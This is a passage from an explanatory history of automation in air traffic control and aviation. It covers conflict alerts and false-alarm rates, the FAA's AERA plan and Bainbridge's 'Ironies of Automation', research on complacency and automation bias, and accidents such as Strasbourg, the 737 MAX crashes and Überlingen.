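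The two minutes must also cover the time people take to respond. Suppose it takes 40 seconds for the controller to notice the flashing, choose an instruction and speak it, and for the pilot to reply and begin the turn. By then, the head-on jets will be nearly 11 miles closer together. That leaves enough time to prevent a collision but not to plan much, so a decision made this late can't be called strategic.

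In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the conflict alert automated part of information analysis. Controllers still had to look for conflicts themselves, because if they waited for the flashing labels, they would have to solve every problem at the last minute. The alert checked their work, which is close to the arrangement Fitts's group suggested in 1951, with machines monitoring people. This early case counts against the claim that automation turned controllers into monitors.

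The conflict alert had a weakness as a backup, though, because it ran on the same computer system as the labels. Controllers lost it along with the labels, when they were most likely to need it. Logan reminded the House Committee on Government Operations that during a changeover to broadband, no conflict alert would catch a pair of aircraft that the controller had overlooked.

### The low-altitude warning

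The second automatic warning alerted the controller when an aircraft was below a designated minimum altitude or about to descend below it (FAA World, 1976). The FAA tested the program in 1975 at Denver's Stapleton airport and at its own experimental centre. In January 1976 it began installing the program at airports that had computer-labelled radar, and planned to finish by November.

The low-altitude check works like the conflict alert, except that it warns of an aircraft getting too close to the ground rather than to another aircraft. Suppose the minimum altitude for an area is 2,500 feet and an aircraft at 4,000 feet is descending at 1,500 feet a minute. It will reach the minimum in one minute, so a program that projects the descent that far ahead will warn the controller, who can then tell the pilot to stop descending. The check needs the aircraft's altitude, which the radar system received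 automatically only from aircraft with the right kind of transponder.

The warning may also be false, because the pilot may be about to level off at 3,000 feet as instructed, and the descent alone does not show that. The conflict alert has the same problem with climbs. In the first example, suppose the controller has already told BAW123 to stop at 33,000 feet, safely below AEU666 at 34,000. If BAW123 is passing 31,000 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, a program that merely extends the climb will predict that it passes through AEU666's level in a minute and a half. The labels will flash even though the controller has already prevented the conflict.

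### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate alert will produce many false alarms if real conflicts are rare. Suppose a program checks 100,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are going to lose separation. If it detects 99 per cent of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the safe pairs, it will catch about 10 conflicts and raise about 100 false alerts, so only about one alert in 11 will be real.

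The phrase "false-alert rate" can therefore mean either the share of safe pairs that trigger an alert, which is 0.1 per cent in this example, or the share of alerts that are false, which is 91 per cent. The designer tends to think of the first figure, while the controller experiences the second. The table shows how the two are related when everything else stays the same.

| Safe pairs wrongly flagged | Real conflicts caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
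|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 | 9% |

A designer could reduce false alerts by having the program look one minute ahead instead of two, but that would halve the controller's time to act. Making the labels flash only for closer predicted approaches would also help, but the program would then miss some real losses of separation. No setting avoids both false alerts and late or missed ones. Because a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people, it makes sense to accept many false alerts.

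Controllers get many nuisance alerts in practice. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) examined how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. They estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. At airport facilities, the estimates were 44 and 61 per cent.

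An alert can be a nuisance even when the program has made no mistake. It may be correct about the aircraft's present motion but useless because the controller has already told the pilot to level off. The estimates of nuisance alerts also rely partly on whether controllers responded, so they may count alerts that mattered as nuisances if controllers ignored them.

Some systems have much higher false alarm rates. The 2024 study *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* covers 315 conflict alerts that a West African system for high-altitude traffic produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller who ignored every alert would rarely have been wrong.

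### Whether controllers stop listening

People who hear many false alarms may ignore a real one or react to it slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found something like this in student pilots, who did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for other traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and got better at the tracking task, apparently because they had shifted their attention to where it was more useful.

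Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alarms also lead controllers to neglect alerts at work. They examined radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts from five American facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true or false, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft lost separation. If false alarms cause neglect, controllers at the facilities with the highest share of false alerts should have failed to respond to true alerts more often, or responded more slowly.

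Wickens and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the 497 alerts, or about 234, were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed responses to true alerts, slower responses, or more losses of separation. The researchers also found that controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

That last finding probably explains the others. The student pilots relied on the alert to notice traffic while they did something else, whereas managing traffic is a controller's main job. A controller who is already turning one of the aircraft does not need to trust the alert. A controller who sees labels flash for BAW123 can tell at once that the flight is about to level off, so the false alert takes a glance to dismiss and is little evidence of whether the next one will be real.

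The study compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts. Radar tracks record what aircraft did, not what controllers noticed, so a controller who saw an alert and decided to wait looks the same as one who ignored it. About half of the alerts were false, compared with 99 per cent in the West African system, so the study does not show that controllers can tolerate any number of false alarms. However, the controllers did not react to a mediocre alert as the laboratory result would predict. The most likely reason is that they were still finding conflicts themselves.

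More than 30 years after the conflict alert came into service, controllers were often ahead of it, which is good evidence that they were still searching for conflicts themselves rather than supervising a machine that did it for them. If a later tool searched well enough that controllers stopped looking, they would depend on its alerts much as the student pilots did, and the reassuring result might no longer apply.

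Even a controller who trusts every conflict alert receives it only after earlier measures for keeping aircraft apart have failed. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management had contributed. A conflict alert cannot correct these failures, because it is issued only when two aircraft are already converging.

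## 1980s: the plan to automate decisions and the problem of monitoring

The conflict alert left every decision to the controller. By 1980 the FAA was planning a computer system that would find conflicts, choose solutions and send the clearances to pilots. The agency called it AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. AERA never entered service in that form, but it started an early argument about what happens to people who supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene.

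*The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981), written for the FAA, described the full version of the plan. The computer would project each flight's route and altitude 10 to 30 minutes ahead and look for aircraft that would come too close to each other. It would then work out a solution that disturbed the flights as little as possible and absorbed any delay the airports required. The clearance would go to the pilot as text or in a synthetic voice, the pilot would acknowledge it electronically, and the computer would check that the aircraft complied.

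The FAA wanted AERA partly to save fuel. Controllers did not have time to coordinate every flight with neighbouring controllers, so standing rules kept whole streams of traffic at different altitudes. Until shortly before 1981, flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the best altitude of 24,000 to 26,000 feet, which made them burn 7 to 8 per cent more fuel. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis reported that on one restricted airway in the Northeast, traffic without the rule would have run into a potential conflict only 1 per cent of the time. If a computer checked every flight, the FAA could drop the rule and have the computer resolve those few conflicts individually.

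The agency also wanted each controller to handle more aircraft and make fewer mistakes. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the plan in *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* (1982) and reported an FAA estimate that each controller might handle twice as many aircraft. The Office attributed about 60 per cent of losses of separation to controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting, inattention and poor coordination. It thought computers were well suited to the repetitive work in which people made these mistakes.

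In August 1981 controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The strike may have made automation more attractive, but it can't have inspired AERA, because Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis had finished their report in March. Some later accounts still connect the two. Domogala's *Back To The Future*, for example, presents AERA as a way to replace troublesome staff.

### Three phases, and the work left to controllers

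MITRE, a non-profit engineering organisation that worked for the FAA, developed AERA in three phases. AERA 1 would predict conflicts, AERA 2 would also suggest solutions for the controller to accept or reject, and AERA 3 would choose the solutions and send them. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer who worked on the third phase, says the FAA's 1985 plan scheduled AERA 1 to be working in 1993 and the other two phases by 2000.

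Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis wrote that in the full system the controller would be "not in the loop" for controlling aircraft and would not have to monitor clearances either. The computer would keep aircraft apart, and the controller would become responsible only when the computer or a pilot reported something unusual. Controllers could still overrule the computer, for example by telling it to solve a conflict with a turn instead of a change of altitude, or by taking over an aircraft completely.

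Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis thought this would leave controllers with more rewarding work, managing traffic flows and the system itself. But AERA would have done most of the strategic work that was supposed to replace information processing in the controller's job, because it planned flights across several sectors and divided delays among them. A few supervisors would have decided on flow restrictions and reroutings, much as the FAA's flow controllers already did.

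Ordinary controllers would have handled the exceptions, including aerial refuelling, formation flights, parachute jumps, emergencies, pilots who objected to a clearance, and any conflict the algorithms failed to solve. They would also have described storms by radio to pilots whose aircraft had no weather display. Some of this work calls for considerable judgment, but little of it is strategic.

### RAND's objection

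In November 1981 Robert Wesson and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, criticised the AERA plan in *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control*, a study for the FAA. They argued that it took controllers out of the decisions and relied on a very complex system never to fail dangerously. They also argued that the better the system worked, the more complacent its managers might become, and the less likely they would be to notice a failure.

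They recommended what they called shared control. The controller would keep primary responsibility for the traffic, while the computer checked the controller's plans, proposed alternatives, and took over some tasks in busy periods. Engineers could introduce these aids one at a time, and each would be useful on its own. As in the 1951 report by Fitts's group, the machine would mostly monitor the person.

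Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis had already asked whether people can monitor a process in which they are not closely involved. They thought this should not be a major problem, because controllers would still resolve occasional conflicts and review traffic flows. This answer is weak, since a controller who deals with a few isolated conflicts may know very little about the other aircraft. They also intended AERA to fail in a way that never required a controller to take over more traffic than one person could manage, which is a better answer.

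Neither side had tested its claims with controllers at work. Shared control would also have limited capacity, because a controller who has to understand every decision can handle only as many aircraft as one person can follow. The FAA wanted to double the number of aircraft per controller, and shared control probably could not have achieved this.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who had studied the operators of industrial plants, made the general case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

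- Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can, but they leave operators the tasks that they do not know how to automate.
- Operators must also watch the automatic system for failures. These are rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events.
- When the system fails, operators have to take over. This requires skill and a current understanding of the process, both of which come from doing the work that the machine now does.
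- The more reliable the system is, the less practice its operators get, so the best systems may need the most investment in training.

Bainbridge also pointed out that when designers automate a decision because a computer can consider more factors in less time, as they often do, an operator can't repeat the calculation quickly enough to check whether the computer followed its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An AERA controller might have noticed an odd clearance, but could not have compared it with every alternative the computer had considered.

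Bainbridge's first point fits AERA's list of exceptions almost perfectly. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives a similar reason for keeping people in air traffic control: designers can't foresee every situation, so somebody must be available when the automation fails. This division of work may be a reasonable one. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the Council judged that controllers can clearly surpass automation at problems that demand creativity, if they have accurate information that stays in view. The rest of Bainbridge's argument explains why a person who has only been watching may be unable to use that ability.

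### How well people watch

The classic evidence on watching for rare events comes from Norman Mackworth's research for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Bainbridge relied on this research when she wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens.

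Mackworth's task was far duller than watching a radar display, and his volunteers had no machine to rely on. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) came closer to the problem of supervising automation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*. Their volunteers, who were not pilots, did a simplified flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel, and watched engine gauges. A computer normally detected and corrected gauge faults, but it sometimes missed one, and the volunteers had to catch it.

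The computer's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught about 82 per cent of the problems the computer missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the missed problems very efficiently even when reliability was constant.

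Together, the two experiments suggest that people neglect to monitor a reliable machine mainly when they have other work to do. AERA's controllers would have had plenty of other work. The FAA also hoped AERA would be far more reliable than the computer in the experiment, which missed one fault in eight even in its better version. At the reliability the FAA hoped for, controllers would have had very few failures to learn from.

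Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected to the word "complacency". Someone with three tasks has to ignore each of them some of the time, and it is sensible to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. An observer can't call this complacent without first working out how often the person should have looked. This is a fair objection to blaming operators, but they can still miss failures that a designer relies on them to catch.

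People also give a machine's advice too much weight, a tendency known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested students, not trained operators, on a simple flight simulation. All of them could see instruments that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

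AERA's designers partly avoided the monitoring problem by having the computer alert the controller to anything unusual. Bainbridge had considered this solution and asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working.

### Losing the picture and losing the skill

An operator who notices a failure may still understand too little of the situation to take over quickly. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make route decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work, and then took the system away. Volunteers who had used full automation were then slower to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed about as much information but understood less of it. Those who had kept part of the decision did better than the full-automation group, which gives some support to RAND's shared control.

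This loss of understanding can happen within one session and is separate from loss of skill, which takes longer. Bainbridge noticed that plant operators who already had the skill sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals is harder to find, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported some in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Some examinations were still done without the AI, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided performance in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

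Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without the AI's help, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of patients (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

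The study does not establish that the AI caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. If the AI helps, this suggests that part of the decline had another cause. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off.

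Bainbridge's premise about watching for rare failures has the best support, at least for people with other work to do. Her premise that skills fade with disuse is plausible, but this study is suggestive at most. All of this evidence comes from outside air traffic control, and the National Research Council warned in 1997 that some effects of automation on people may not carry over from one field to another. Later researchers tested air traffic controllers as monitors.

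### How long a takeover takes

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters when a controller loses the mental picture of the traffic. Suppose one controller can handle 15 aircraft by hand, an automated sector holds 30, and the computer stops sending clearances while the radar display and its labels still work. The computer normally solves a conflict six minutes before the two aircraft would meet, so the most urgent unsolved conflict could be six minutes away. Suppose that conflict involves two jets flying head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots.

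The controller needs 15 seconds to notice the failure if an alarm sounds, or perhaps 90 seconds if it does not. Reading each aircraft's label and working out where it is going takes 5 seconds. Once one jet has turned 30 degrees off its old track, it moves sideways at 4 nautical miles a minute, so it needs 75 seconds to open a 5-mile gap.

| Step | With an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 15 s | 90 s |
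| Understand the positions and paths of 30 aircraft | 150 s | 150 s |
| Decide which aircraft to turn | 15 s | 15 s |
| Speak the clearance and hear it read back | 10 s | 10 s |
| Pilot turns to the new heading | 30 s | 30 s |
| Gap opens to 5 miles | 75 s | 75 s |
| Total | 4 min 55 s | 6 min 10 s |

The controller has 65 seconds to spare with an alarm but is 10 seconds late without one. In that case the jets pass a little over 4 miles apart, which is a loss of separation but not a collision. Understanding the traffic takes the most time, and a controller who had been issuing the clearances could skip most of that step. Five seconds per aircraft may also be too low, since the estimate from Indianapolis, where controllers had lost their labels, was at least twice that.

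If the conflict alert still works, it flashes the two jets' labels, so the controller does not have to search all 30 aircraft for the pair. At this closing speed, the flashing starts about 2 minutes 19 seconds before the jets would meet. The last four steps in the table take 2 minutes 10 seconds, which leaves the controller nine seconds to notice the flashing and no time to check whether the turn will send the jet towards a third aircraft.

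A controller who solves the first conflict still has to manage the rest of the traffic. If 15 aircraft take all of a controller's time, 30 create at least two minutes of work every minute. Conflicts increase faster than traffic because each one involves a pair of aircraft. Doubling the traffic from 15 to 30 aircraft raises the number of pairs from 105 to 435.

Neighbouring controllers can help by refusing to send more aircraft, but the sector empties slowly. If each flight takes 15 minutes to cross the sector and the 30 aircraft leave at even intervals, two leave every minute, and the number takes seven and a half minutes to fall to 15. The neighbours may also have 30 aircraft each and nowhere to put the ones they are holding back.

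### Ways to make failure survivable

Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis saw this problem and tried to remove the need for a quick takeover. AERA would continually prepare a backup clearance for every aircraft and store it outside the control centre. If the centre failed, the system would send these clearances automatically. Some aircraft would carry on into a neighbouring centre's airspace if their path there was safe. Others would circle where they were or fly to a free holding area. Controllers would then lead the circling aircraft out at a pace they could manage.

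A preliminary analysis suggested that about half the aircraft could simply fly out, which would leave 15 in the hypothetical sector. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis assumed that each would have at least 45 minutes of reserve fuel, so controllers would have to lead out one every three minutes, which is far easier than taking over 30 at once. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that such a backup was necessary, because controllers would struggle to run the system by hand without one.

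The stored clearances are a strong reply to RAND when the failure is obvious. They are less useful if the computer keeps running but sends bad clearances, because nothing triggers the backup. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis proposed having several programs calculate each result independently and comparing their answers. This would catch many faults, but programs that all use the same wrong wind forecast may agree on a wrong answer. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis also wanted a separate conflict alert that would itself send avoidance instructions if the controller did not intervene.

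Bainbridge mainly suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by training on a simulator. Controllers using AERA would need such practice because total outages were meant to be rare. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis thought each centre should have less than one in 20 years. A controller is on duty for about a quarter of the hours in a week, and would therefore expect to work for at least 80 years before experiencing one. Domogala argues that if people must be available for emergencies, somebody has to pay to keep them competent.

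However, controllers working by hand can handle only 15 aircraft, so they never practise with the 30 they would have to take over. A simulator can present 30, but, as Bainbridge observed, instructors can't simulate failures that nobody has thought of. Practice also maintains controllers' skill but doesn't give them a current picture of the traffic, and forming that picture took more time than any other step in the calculation.

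Another approach is graceful degradation, in which a system loses its functions one at a time instead of all at once. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis wanted to spread AERA's functions over many small computers, so that a fault in handling flight plans would not stop the radar tracking. This would have helped the Indianapolis controllers, who lost their labels and the conflict alert together. But Bainbridge warned that operators may not notice a gradual decline in a machine's performance until it is serious, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The two ideas are compatible if each small failure sets off a clear alarm.

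The most dependable protection is a cap on traffic. With 15 aircraft, the controller in the example would solve the first conflict in time even without an alarm, and could then keep up with the rest. With 28, the controller would still barely solve the first conflict in time, but would soon fall behind. A cap should therefore depend on how many aircraft a person can handle for several minutes, not just on how quickly that person can react. But with a cap of 15, the FAA would lose the extra capacity that was one of its main reasons for wanting AERA. Backup clearances were meant to keep that capacity safely, but nobody found out whether they would have worked.

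### The end of the host programme

AERA depended on a much larger project, the Advanced Automation System, which was to replace controllers' computers and workstations nationwide. The FAA awarded IBM the development contract in July 1988, with an estimated cost of $4.3 billion and completion planned for 1998. AERA was to arrive with the last of the system's five components.

By April 1994 the official cost estimate was $5.9 billion, according to *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), testimony to Congress by an official of its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO). An FAA task force thought $6.9 billion more likely and expected the new workstations for en-route centres to be more than four years late. Li blamed an overly ambitious plan, poor supervision of IBM, and the FAA's failure to settle on what it wanted. For example, the agency had been slow to decide what the electronic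 replacement for paper flight strips should look like.

The FAA restructured the programme in 1994, reducing some parts and replacing others, although people usually say it was cancelled. GAO calculated in 1998 that the agency had spent $2.6 billion by then and wasted $1.5 billion of it.

Nelson blames Congress for focusing on the rising cost to the federal budget and ignoring larger benefits to airlines and passengers. He had worked on the cost-benefit analysis, which found that the new system would not save the FAA money. Controllers' pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled, so moving them into fewer, busier centres would have raised the cost of each controller. Nelson admits that the people involved never agreed on what went wrong. His account is compatible with Li's, since poor management could have raised the cost and a tight budget could have made Congress unwilling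 to pay it.

None of these reasons concerned people's ability to supervise AERA, so the programme's end did not prove RAND or Bainbridge right. Nelson recalls telling controllers that they would be better off supervising the automation than making tactical decisions under pressure, but he never had a simulation good enough to show them the supervisory role. By 2011, the only AERA function he knew to be in use was a version of its conflict prediction, which left the choice of solution to the controller.

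## 1980s to 2000s: automation surprise in cockpits and control rooms

AERA never gave controllers a machine to supervise, but airline pilots had one by the 1980s. On the Boeing 757, the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320, a flight management system could fly a programmed route, including climbs and descents, for most of the journey. Researchers could therefore study professionals supervising automation in their daily work. They found that pilots usually managed well but sometimes could not explain what the aircraft did.

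Researchers call such an event an automation surprise. The machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something expected.

### How a surprise arises

Many surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how a machine interprets its instructions. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude with a flight management system. In the 737-300's vertical speed mode, for example, the pilot sets a rate of climb and the autopilot holds it. In level change mode, the autopilot holds an airspeed instead, and the rate of climb depends on the engines' spare power.

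Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot in vertical speed mode sets a climb of 3,000 feet a minute. As the air thins, the engines can't sustain that rate and the aircraft slows. To keep it from becoming dangerously slow, the system automatically switches to level change mode, and the climb drops to 1,000 feet a minute. Nobody has touched a control, and the main sign of the change is a new abbreviation on a display that already shows several. The pilot still expects to reach the new level in two minutes, and so does a controller who is relying on that climb to keep the aircraft clear of another.

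A mode can also change as a side effect of an action the pilot takes for another reason. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990, killing 92 people. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also started a mode called open descent, which idles the engines and maintains speed by descending. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its previous target, and so had no reason to check for a new mode.

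A mode error is an action that would be correct in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes it as a joint breakdown that requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same input has two meanings.

### What pilots knew about their aircraft

Earl Wiener, who studied the new cockpits for NASA, surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. Sarter and Woods report that about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent agreed that they did not understand some of its modes and features.

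Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about automation surprises to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. In one incident, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew left the old figure in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

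The pilots filed 28 reports of modes that changed without a command. Another 54 reports described entries that the computer rejected, often because three slightly different versions of its software were in service and each required a different format. Pilots who had had problems were probably more likely to reply, so the reports show which kinds of problems occurred but not how common they were.

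For a more direct test, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included events that earlier pilots had found difficult, and questioned the participants during quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any routine task, such as changing the route. They did much worse on unusual ones. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 described pulling the throttles back but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed them forward again below 64 knots. Only five could name both mode labels that should appear during the take-off run.

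The pilots also had to explain how to cancel the automatic approach mode, which they might need to do quickly if a controller turned them away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to cancel it, and seven knew none. When the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the guidance symbols had disappeared.

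Sarter and Woods chose events they expected to cause difficulty, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary flying. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off instead of performing it, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand in any case. But most of the 20 were experienced on the aircraft, so inexperience is unlikely to explain all the gaps.

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

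The simulated trip also suggests that operators use automation strategically mainly when they have time to plan ahead. Sarter and Woods call full route programming the strategic level of automation, because the pilot enters a sequence of targets for the computer to follow. At 29,000 feet, where there was time, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots used it for an unplanned descent. Soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 preferred to join a new track using a simpler mode that took one instruction at a time, since programming would have kept them looking down at a keyboard. Wiener called automation clumsy when it helped most in quiet periods and added work in busy ones.

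### Strasbourg: one number with two meanings

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain ridge on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The crew had to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set either a descent angle or a descent rate with the same knob and read the setting in the same small window, using a button to switch between the two.

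In angle mode, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as –3.3. In rate mode, the window left out the last two zeros, so –33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. A label next to the number identified the mode, but the numbers differed only by a decimal point. Sarter and Woods criticise this kind of display because a pilot has to check the label to know what the number means. They point out that the two targets sound quite different when spoken but look almost the same in the window.

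French investigators considered it likely, but could not prove, that the crew meant to set a descent angle while the system was in descent-rate mode. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet a minute, so this mistake would have made the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast as the crew intended. The altitude and descent-rate instruments showed the rapid descent, but it was dark, the aircraft was in cloud, and a late change of approach had kept the crew busy. The airline had not fitted its aircraft with a ground-proximity warning system.

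At Strasbourg, unlike at Bangalore, the automation apparently did not change mode, and the pilots mistakenly believed that they had changed it themselves. Airbus later altered the window to show all four digits of a descent rate, so that pilots could distinguish –3300 from –3.3 without having to be more attentive.

### The 737 MAX: a function pilots had not heard of

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. Its crew were fighting a function that Boeing had left out of their manuals, whereas the pilots at Strasbourg had learned that the two modes existed. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing had added it because the aircraft's larger engines affected how it handled at steep nose-up angles. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying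 by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air.

On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it again with switches on the control column, and five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots could see a large wheel beside their knees turn whenever the tail setting changed. But another automatic function also turned it in normal flight, so they could not tell from the wheel alone that something new was happening.

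A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and continued to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore recover without knowing about MCAS if they recognised the symptoms as a tail-control fault for which they already had a procedure.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA drew airlines' attention to that procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same kind of sensor failure and switched off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand against the air pressure on the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

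Lack of information helps explain the first accident much better than the second. Telling operators what a machine may do is of limited use if they can't physically carry out the remedy in time. Boeing's redesign compared two sensors, allowed MCAS to act only once per event, and limited its force so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column.

### Überlingen: a machine the controller could not see

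Automation can also mislead a controller who is not using it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre, on tracks that crossed almost at a right angle. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the event.

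One controller was working while his colleague rested. The BFU found that managers had tolerated this practice on quiet nights for years. According to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, the two jets were the only aircraft in that upper sector. But the controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on another radio frequency.

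Technicians were doing maintenance on the centre's computers, which were running in a reduced mode that did not show conflict alerts on the controller's display. An audible alert still worked and went off about half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The maintenance had also disabled the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

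Both aircraft carried TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out from the replies how soon they might meet. It first calls out "traffic" so that the pilots start looking, and then, if the danger continues, tells them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. None of this depends on the ground, so TCAS kept working when Zurich's alerts did not. But Zurich's display did not show TCAS instructions either. The BFU's timeline runs as follows:

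| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is already pushing the nose down | Finishes the instruction |
| 33 | Has begun to descend | Copilot points out the TCAS instruction; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
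| 29 | | Acknowledges the controller | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Reports a TCAS descent by radio | | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

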